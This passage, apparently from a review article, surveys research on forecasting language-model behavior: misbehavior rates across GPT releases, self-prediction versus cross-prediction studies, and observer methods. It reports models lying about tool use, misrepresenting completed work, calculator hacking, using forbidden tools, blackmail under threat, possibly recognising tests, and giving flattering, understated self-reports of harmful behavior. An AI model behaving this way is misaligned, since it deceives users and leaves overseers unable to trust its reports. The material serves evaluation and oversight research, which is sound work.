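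Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 20 for a true rate of 10 is as wrong as 200 for 100. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

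Williams and colleagues compared these two forecasters directly, in a test they had registered in advance. If K of N responses showed a kind of misbehavior and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score was:

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no evidence that it is an improvement (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

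| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. This success was outweighed by its errors on fabricated facts and on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become less common, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

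The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much, so it can't tell which forecast to trust.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the software used to rerun the model. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that a different procedure for generating responses caused it, and they have since corrected this. The same weights behaved differently because of how a company ran them, as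 with the server faults at Anthropic.

For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week while a single version was deployed than it did between successive versions. Changes in the system prompt and in what users asked may explain part of this. A forecast based on the most recent conversations might therefore do better than one based on a longer period, although the researchers did not test this directly.

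Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders could make these forecasts for any model they can run, but for most commercial models only after release.

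These results don't show how well the simulation would predict a single response. Even fabricated facts, the most common misbehavior, appeared in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's responses, so a forecaster could miss every case and still be right about 99.7% of the time. Always predicting no calculator hacking would have been right more than 99.9% of the time, whether the true rate was 1.7 or 35.2 per 100,000.

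## Can a model predict its own choices better than another model can?

A language model might have information about its own tendencies that nobody could get from samples of its outputs. If so, the best way to predict its choices would be to ask it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis.

A model can describe itself accurately without being able to predict its own choices better than another model can. It may describe itself as giving in too easily when users disagree because its training data contained that remark about language models, and any model trained on similar text could give the same description. Researchers therefore compare self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own behavior, with cross-prediction, in which a different model predicts it. If both have the same evidence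 about the first model's past behavior and the first model still predicts more accurately, it may be using information that the other lacks.

### Hypothetical questions

Binder and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and much of the later work responds to it. They asked the model hypothetical questions about a property of its answer to a quoted prompt, such as the answer's second character, because a model asked for the answer itself could simply respond to the prompt as usual. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

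Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as the most-common-choice baseline. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct reply. GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Random guessing would score below 50%, because some questions had two possible replies and others had many. The trained GPT-4o still did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its answer.

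For the cross-prediction test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the same number and mix of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behavior as Llama was. Llama, the less capable model, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points for the older GPT-3.5.

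The trained models could also partly predict how often they would give each answer. On one dataset, where the models continued lists of animals, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Binder and colleagues trained on answers at temperature zero, which don't show the second or third most likely answer, so Llama could not have learned these probabilities from the examples. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

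In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained to predict its own behavior, then fine-tuned on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behavior. The second round of training included no hypothetical questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behavior with 35.4% accuracy and its old behavior with 21.7%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept describing its old behavior.

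Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. The hypothetical question contains the original prompt, so the model can internally compute its answer with the same weights that would normally produce it, then report the second character. Fine-tuning that changes the answer also changes the simulation, which would explain why the predictions followed the new behavior.

Simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models could not beat the baseline at predicting the length of an answer, the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. A model can perhaps compute one word internally before replying, but probably not a whole story. The models also lost their advantage when predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it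 about Llama with 76.5%. Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

### Does similarity explain the advantage?

Llama may predict its own choices better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o was trained on different data and behaves differently. If so, a third model very similar to Llama might predict Llama's choices just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested for self-knowledge while controlling for similarity.

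The study used 21 open models, including some that differ only in their random training seed. It first compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences, which directly measures which one the model is more likely to write. It then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

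On Song and colleagues' grammar questions, a model's replies did not correlate significantly better with its own probabilities than with those of a closely related model. The correlations with its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Correlations with unrelated models' probabilities were 0.03 lower, but this difference reversed once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar each pair's probabilities were. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result.

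These findings are weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues than they first appear, because Song and colleagues did not fine-tune any model, and Binder and colleagues had also found little self-knowledge before fine-tuning. Preferring one sentence over another is also a different task from predicting an answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. But their objection to the earlier design still applies, because Binder and colleagues never compared a model with a nearly identical one.

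*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own internal workings did so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones. It also found that models did better the more similar they were to the one they were explaining, so a model's advantage in explaining itself could be the extreme case of that trend.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cross-prediction test on a more varied task. The model sees one of its own conversations and must predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would change a specific behavior. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such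 examples about themselves and on the same number about each other.

Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models, but there the edit was always the removal of a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, as the hint experiments by Binder and colleagues suggest. Or both models may need to learn the target's general habits before private information could help, and that takes more examples on a varied task.

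### When the prompt alone is enough

A model can appear to know itself when it is only reading the prompt well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined experiments in which a model saw sentences labeled according to its own activations and then had to label new ones. A simple classifier did as well as the model or better, using only the numerical codes for the input words before the model had processed them in context. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that a model has access to its activations.

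One of the reexamined experiments is close to predicting a choice. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris reads a text claiming it is Rome, then predicts how strongly it represents each belief internally. The original study sorted the strengths into three levels. Llama 3 70B predicted the right level 46% of the time for the belief it had learned and 54% for the one in the text. The simple classifier, given only two words such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time. It beat Gemma 3 27B by eight or nine percentage points.

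This criticism does not apply to the main result of Binder and colleagues. The competing model had the same prompt and thousands of examples of the target's behavior, but it still predicted the target less accurately than the target predicted itself. Singh and colleagues accept that this result is consistent with a model simulating its own computation, which they count as privileged access. They don't call it introspection because they also require the model to represent facts about its own internal states, which simulation doesn't need. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting the model's choices, because a successful simulation would be just as useful.

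Other evidence of introspection has little to do with predicting choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns representing a concept into Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported an insertion when the prompt alone had pushed them toward the concept, so the models may be detecting that something is odd. Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, noticing an inserted concept is a different skill from predicting a decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result: models guessed their own sampling temperature no better than they guessed other models'.

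### Predicting a choice made after reasoning

Binder and colleagues mostly asked about short answers. Many current models reason at length before they choose, so a model that predicts a choice without reasoning has to anticipate where the reasoning will lead. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) includes this task in a benchmark of self-prediction. The questions are 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which three other models disagreed substantially. The model decides ten times with reasoning, which gives an estimate of its choice rate. In ten more runs, it has to say without reasoning what it would decide.

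Naphade and colleagues measure the distance between the actual probabilities p and the predicted ones q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero when the predicted rate matches the actual rate. If a model picks the first action in 90% of its reasoned decisions, a prediction of 80% gives a divergence of about 0.04, and a prediction of 40% gives about 0.55.

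GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned decisions diverged from those decisions much less than its answers without reasoning did, so it could partly anticipate how reasoning would change its choice. This doesn't show privileged access, since another model might anticipate GPT-5.2's decisions equally well. Asking for a prediction may also have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest something similar about Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention more widely over the prompt when it had to predict its own behavior.

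Across the whole benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had no training on the target's behavior, so they had less evidence than the other models in the test by Binder and colleagues. The advantage also seems modest. The benchmark's summary table appears to list each model's score as a predictor next to the average score of models predicting themselves. On reasoned decisions, self-prediction scored 69% and the ten listed models averaged 62%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 70%. On predicting a particular word of the answer, Llama beat self-prediction by about six points.

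### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest test, and they used more demanding comparisons. They wanted to know whether a model can say in which situations it is more likely to behave in a certain way. The nine evaluations measure:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
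- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules as its customer service agent
- passing an airline customer on to a human
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened

The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each prediction method on one part of the data and scored the methods on a separate part. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

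| Information available | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | 0.28 |
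| The exact test questions | The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| The model's behavior in similar invented scenarios | Measured rates, with no question asked | 0.14 |
| Other models' behavior in the same situations | Average of their measured rates | 0.53 |

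When a model was given only a description, its answers about itself provided almost no useful information. Showing it the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, so the extra accuracy did not depend on the model answering about itself. The other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's choices better than the target's own answers did.

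Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behavior. When a model had seen the questions, its answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. They conclude that a model's self-description mostly reflects a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

The best predictor was the average behavior of other models, which did not involve the target. A model can therefore be a poor judge of its own tendencies and still be fairly predictable to others, and in Newcomb's problem it is the others' accuracy that matters. But this predictor requires other models' measured rates in the same situations, so it can't be used in a situation where no model has been tested.

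An obvious objection is that the models may all behave alike, which would leave little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the predictable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the share is 21%. It was only about 4% for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects difficult, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. For rule-breaking, the other models' average correlated at −0.09 with the model's rates, so a model that knew itself could clearly have predicted better. But the model's own predictions from the exact questions correlated at only 0.11, while other models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.24. These figures come from only seven situations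 per model, and the model sees only the start of a long interaction in this kind of evaluation.

The larger models' slightly higher scores do not suggest self-knowledge. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the frontier models' correlation when predicting from a description was only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', though the confidence interval, −0.12 to 0.17, does not rule out a real improvement. When they saw the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. But the frontier models did equally well when asked about AI agents in general, and their answers fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

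Correlation can't measure how well an observer predicts behavior that never varies. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the 480 runs of the test involving blackmail, so Blandfort and Pawar had to drop these cases. An observer, or the models themselves, would have been right every time by predicting good behavior. The models may also have recognized the test, which the study could not detect.

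### The flattering bias

Asking models about themselves rather than a generic AI agent mainly made their predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for the generic agent when working from a description, and nine points lower when they saw the exact questions. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves, so the shift is not a general preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the analyses they specified in advance.

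The self-reports understated the actual rates by 19 points on average, and by 42 points on the evaluation of forbidden tools. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any exam subject, so its predictions could not identify the subjects where it was more likely to do so. Even when a model ranks the situations correctly, understating the rates this much can reverse the prediction of a single choice, as it did for the low forecaster in the earlier example.

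The models may not know their rates, or they may avoid admitting them. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model sees a list of behaviors and says only how many it would engage in, so it never has to admit to a specific one. Comparing this number with its answer for a list without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of the rate. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the correlation between the estimates and actual behavior was 0.00, so giving the models deniability did not reveal hidden knowledge of their rates.

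Asking which of two situations would more likely lead to the behavior worked better, with a correlation of 0.22 from descriptions alone. It also doesn't require the model to state an incriminating number. On the forbidden-tools test, models denied nearly all misuse when asked directly for their own rates, and asking for comparisons instead raised the correlation from 0.00 to 0.21. Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its record on this test with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. Blandfort and Pawar say that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. They recommend that an observer who has to ask show the model the exact questions and ask about AI agents in general, which is as accurate as asking about the model itself and less biased.

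### Training a model on its own record

Following Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to other evaluations. Training on rates improved their reports of rates but not their predictions from exact questions, and training on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts but not for general tendencies.

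Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile this with the earlier success. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, and fine-tuning can teach it to report that information. But no single computation represents how often the model gives in to users across a whole subject. The model would have to work through many conversations to determine this rate, so fine-tuning can only teach it to repeat a number.

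The number can also be out of date as soon as training ends, because fine-tuning a model on its record changes its behavior. Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and its developers train it to report this. If the training lowers the rate to 25%, the reported 40% describes the model before training. The developers could train it again to say 25%, but the rate might change again. The report will match the behavior only once a round of training leaves the rate unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and found that a single round of training taught the models about their earlier behavior.

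Two studies suggest that the problem is manageable in some cases. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to exam questions containing hints, while its behavior kept changing. The explanations followed the model's current behavior as long as at least 70% of the training examples matched that behavior. At 60% or below, they matched neither the current model nor the original. Karvonen and colleagues instead kept the behavior nearly fixed by penalizing differences between the trained and original models' next-token probabilities on ordinary conversations. The remaining change was about as small as that from storing the weights with fewer digits, but the model did not get better at predicting the effects of edits.

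### What is left of the case for self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues' results remain the best evidence that a model can predict its own choices better than another model can. The advantage was large whichever model was the target, and extra training data for the competing model did not remove it. Nobody has shown that similarity between predictor and target accounts for the advantage. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model very similar to the target, such as a version trained from a different random seed, on the same record of the target's choices, and see whether it predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself.

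There are also smaller signs of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions of its own choices added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behavior. After controlling for the other models, the correlation was 0.12, and it was positive in 52 of 87 cases. However, a model could produce this result by reading the questions carefully, without knowing anything about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict that model better than explanations written by different models do.

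A model's advantage in predicting itself is clearest when an observer could easily test the behavior directly. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who can ask a model how it would answer a prompt can instead run the prompt and see the answer. Self-prediction would be more useful for long stories, extended work as an agent, or situations that are impractical to test, but the experiments on long answers and on tendencies across situations found little or no advantage.

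## How well can an observer predict choices in new situations from past ones?

An observer often has a record of the target model's choices but no samples from the situation it has to predict. Blandfort and Pawar predicted such choices most accurately by averaging other models' behavior, and poorly by sampling the target in invented scenarios similar to the new one. Other researchers have tried to predict from the target's own outputs, ranging from a single past answer to thousands of transcripts.

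### One past answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests observers on pairs of similar questions. The observer sees the target model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to the other. The paper uses 1,000 pairs from each of seven public datasets. Six datasets call for a judgment based on a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. The two profiles in a pair differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about which group of pedestrians a car should hit. Every question has two possible answers.

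Five language models acted as observers and predicted the choices of 18 target models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the observers knew only the target's past answer, their average accuracy was 63.8% for Gemma 3 1B, the hardest target to predict, and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the easiest.

Predicting that the target will repeat its past answer is a better baseline than guessing, which would score 50%. The observers often predicted changes that did not happen. When the target's answer stayed the same, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly predicted a change 17.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B 38.8% of the time. If the answer stayed the same in 75% of the pairs, for example, repeating the past answer would have beaten three of the five observers.

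Qwen3 0.6B almost always chose the same option throughout a dataset, so anyone who had seen a few dozen of its answers could have predicted nearly all the rest. But the language models acting as observers were right only 65.7% of the time. They may have predicted its choices from the details of each case, as if it chose the way they would.

### What an explanation adds

The researchers then gave the observers the target's explanation of its past answer as well. This raised accuracy for all 18 targets, by between 3.8 points (Qwen3 0.6B) and 10.8 points (Gemma 3 4B). They also report the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

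normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of about 35%. Repeated runs of two target models suggest that a perfect observer would be right about 94% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 97% on Gemma 3 27B. The actual observers reached 81% on both.

The table shows each observer's results, averaged over the targets. A false change is a predicted change in a pair where the target's answer stayed the same.

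| Observer | Accuracy, past answer only | Accuracy, with explanation | False changes, past answer only | False changes, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

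Explanations helped the weaker observers most, largely by stopping them from predicting changes that did not happen. They may not have helped much in spotting real changes. Assuming the answer stayed the same in 75% of the pairs, Qwen3-32B caught about 76% of the real changes without the explanations and 69% with them, while Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly, from 69% to 72%.

All five observers were wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% of the pairs for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3 0.6B. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Misleading explanations don't account for all of these errors. Qwen3-32B's answers vary so much between runs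 that even a perfect observer would be wrong about 6% of the time, and all five observers were wrong in 7.4% of its pairs.

Explanations also helped more on some subjects than others. The normalized gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The gain was also small on a set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These results suggest that an observer should rely less on a model's explanations when the choice concerns values.

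Much of the benefit doesn't require the target's own explanation. When the researchers substituted an explanation written by a different model that had given the same answer, the normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, or roughly one point of accuracy. An observer who saw only the answer could therefore have another model explain it and predict almost as well. The observer also doesn't need the target's full reasoning, which many companies hide. For the Qwen3 models, explanations averaging 135 words were more useful than the reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

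In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, explanations became less useful as the two questions differed in more features. The main results therefore apply to situations very close to one the observer has already seen.

### Many answers about the same case

A single past answer doesn't show how close the target model was to answering differently. An observer can learn more by questioning it about the same case in several ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each of nine models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three areas. The cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player might secretly be a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

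One of the 16 questions asked for a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease. Two others asked the model to place that probability on a scale or in a range. The remaining 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these came with instructions in three equivalent forms. For example, the model might have to test anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or consider a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise.

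Smolin and Wilder summarize a model's answers about a case in a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief, for example, that the patient is ill. They then predict the model's decisions from z. To predict its response to a form of instruction that they had not used to fit the formula, they use:

logit P(act) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and τ is the probability at which the instructions call for action. The parameters α and β, fitted to the model's other choices, describe its bias toward acting and how sharply it responds to the threshold. If α is 0, β is 3 and the threshold is 20%, a model with a belief of 40% acts about 95% of the time, and one with a belief of 10% acts about 8% of the time.

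They fitted the parameters on one set of cases and tested the predictions on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the model's probability answers and predicted its 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different outcomes that a prediction puts in the right order. For a decision between two options, this is the AUROC.

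For the most capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when the form of instruction, the subject area, or both were new. Allowing a second hidden number or a more flexible link between z and the choices did not improve the predictions.

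The observer may need to ask only one question. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The questions were about the patient or the game, not about how the model tends to behave, so the models did not need self-knowledge. The result is therefore compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' answers about themselves predict their behavior poorly. The observer still needs to question the target about the specific case in which it will choose.

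Answers from one run of a model are also weaker evidence about its choices in another run than about its choices in the same run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the observer's evidence came from the same reasoning as the predicted choice.

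### From one game to another

Many choices require a model to weigh its own interests against someone else's, and a probability alone does not determine what it will do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a model's choices in one game to estimate what it values, then used the estimates to predict its choices in another.

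The study used three two-player games, each lasting up to five rounds. In the public goods game, players can contribute tokens to a common fund. In the collective-risk game, they may lose their savings if their combined contributions are too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. In each round, the model chose a number from 0 to 10 and played against a scripted partner whose rule it knew.

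An invented example shows why an observer should carry over a player's preferences and not its choices. Suppose each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing. A player who cares equally about both payoffs contributes everything, because it values a contributed token at 0.65 and a kept token at only 0.5. Now suppose a player in the collective-risk game must contribute 3 of its 10 tokens to avoid a 50% chance of losing them all. Even the selfish player should contribute, since it will keep 7 tokens for certain instead of 5 on average. An observer who copied this player's choice from the public goods game would predict no contribution, while one who had inferred its preferences would predict a contribution of 3.

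Abels and colleagues estimated the weight that a model places on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between them, and an environmental outcome. They also estimated how imperfectly the model pursues these goals, including how often it chooses at random, plans only one round ahead, or repeats its previous action. They tested three open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Each model played 500 scenarios of each game under 24 personas, such as someone who cares mainly about the environment, and again without a persona.

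They used the estimates, without refitting them, to predict choices in another game. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark that assumed the model would perfectly pursue the preferences its persona prescribed. The transferred estimates were usually at least as accurate as the benchmark, including in every transfer to the collective-risk game. They were slightly less accurate for Qwen 3.8 27B in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse Glimmer 30B in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

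This shows that preferences carry over to some extent, since the transferred estimates did not use the persona descriptions. But the benchmark is fairly easy to beat because the models did not play perfectly, so estimates that beat it might still not beat an observer who always predicted the most common action. The study also used only one wording for each game and persona, and the partner's behavior was known, which is rarely true of a real opponent.

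Standard questionnaires predicted the choices less well than another game did. Abels and colleagues also fitted their model to answers on 15 tests of preferences, many of them developed for human participants. Without a persona, all three language models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests but almost none in the games. Predictions based on the tests therefore underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, even in the final round, when no planning was necessary.

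### Follow-up questions

An observer can also ask the target about an answer it has just given, without taking the replies at face value. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, append each follow-up question separately to the original question and answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), describes the questions as ones about the target's confidence or belief in its answer. For each question, the observer records the probability that the target would say yes:

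z_j = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up question j)

The observer does this for many answers whose outcome it already knows, then trains a simple linear classifier to predict the outcome from the list of probabilities. Even if the target always answers that it is confident, the probabilities can help predict the outcome if its probability of saying yes is slightly lower when it is wrong.

Sam and colleagues report that their method reliably predicts whether an answer is correct on question-answering and reasoning tests, sometimes better than classifiers that read the model's activations. The method could also detect a system prompt that instructed a model to give wrong answers or put bugs in its code, and could tell different models apart.

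These results are useful, but none is a forecast, because the target has already given its answer. An observer who wants to predict choices may find the method most useful for checking whether an old record still applies. If the replies to the follow-up questions look like those of another model, or of the same model with a different system prompt, the record could be misleading. The method uses next-token probabilities, which many commercial services no longer reveal, so an observer might have to estimate each one by asking the question many times.

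### A trained forecaster

Levy and colleagues trained separate models, called forecasters, to read one transcript of a target model's prompt, reasoning and answer. One forecaster predicts how likely the target is to repeat its answer if it runs again. Another predicts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. They trained the forecasters on repeated runs of the target, some with parts of the prompt deleted, so the training needed no human labels.

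The targets were two small open models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same transcripts but not trained on the target. They measured the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual values. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-2B.

| Observer | Would the target repeat its answer? | Which parts of the prompt matter? |
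|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The frontier models were particularly poor at predicting from the target's reasoning whether it would repeat its answer. The trained forecaster was much better and needed less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. OLMo-3-7B-Think did worse than either frontier model when it read its own transcripts, but it is much smaller, so the comparison is not a fair test of self-knowledge.

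The reasoning text mainly helped predict repetition. For OLMo, removing it from the forecaster's input reduced the correlation for repeated answers from 0.57 to 0.32, but barely changed the correlation for parts of the prompt (0.72 to 0.71). A transcript therefore seems to contain signs of how settled an answer is, even if a capable reader can't recognize them.

When Levy and colleagues started the forecaster from random weights instead of the target's own, the correlations for OLMo fell from 0.57 to 0.48 for repeated answers and from 0.72 to 0.53 for parts of the prompt. Random weights lack the knowledge that any trained language model has, so this comparison doesn't show whether the forecaster needs the target's own weights. Starting it from a different trained model, as an outside observer of a commercial model would have to do, could test that.

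The forecaster was also weak on unfamiliar material. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of three datasets (mathematical word problems, factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and logic puzzles) and tested it on the third. The correlations for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. After up to about 600 steps of training on the new dataset, they rose to 0.54 for factual claims and 0.44 for logic puzzles, but only to 0.19 for word problems. The forecaster transferred better within a single type of material. After training on other kinds of factual claims, it still beat both frontier models on claims about numbers without further training.

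### Which choices and models are easiest to predict

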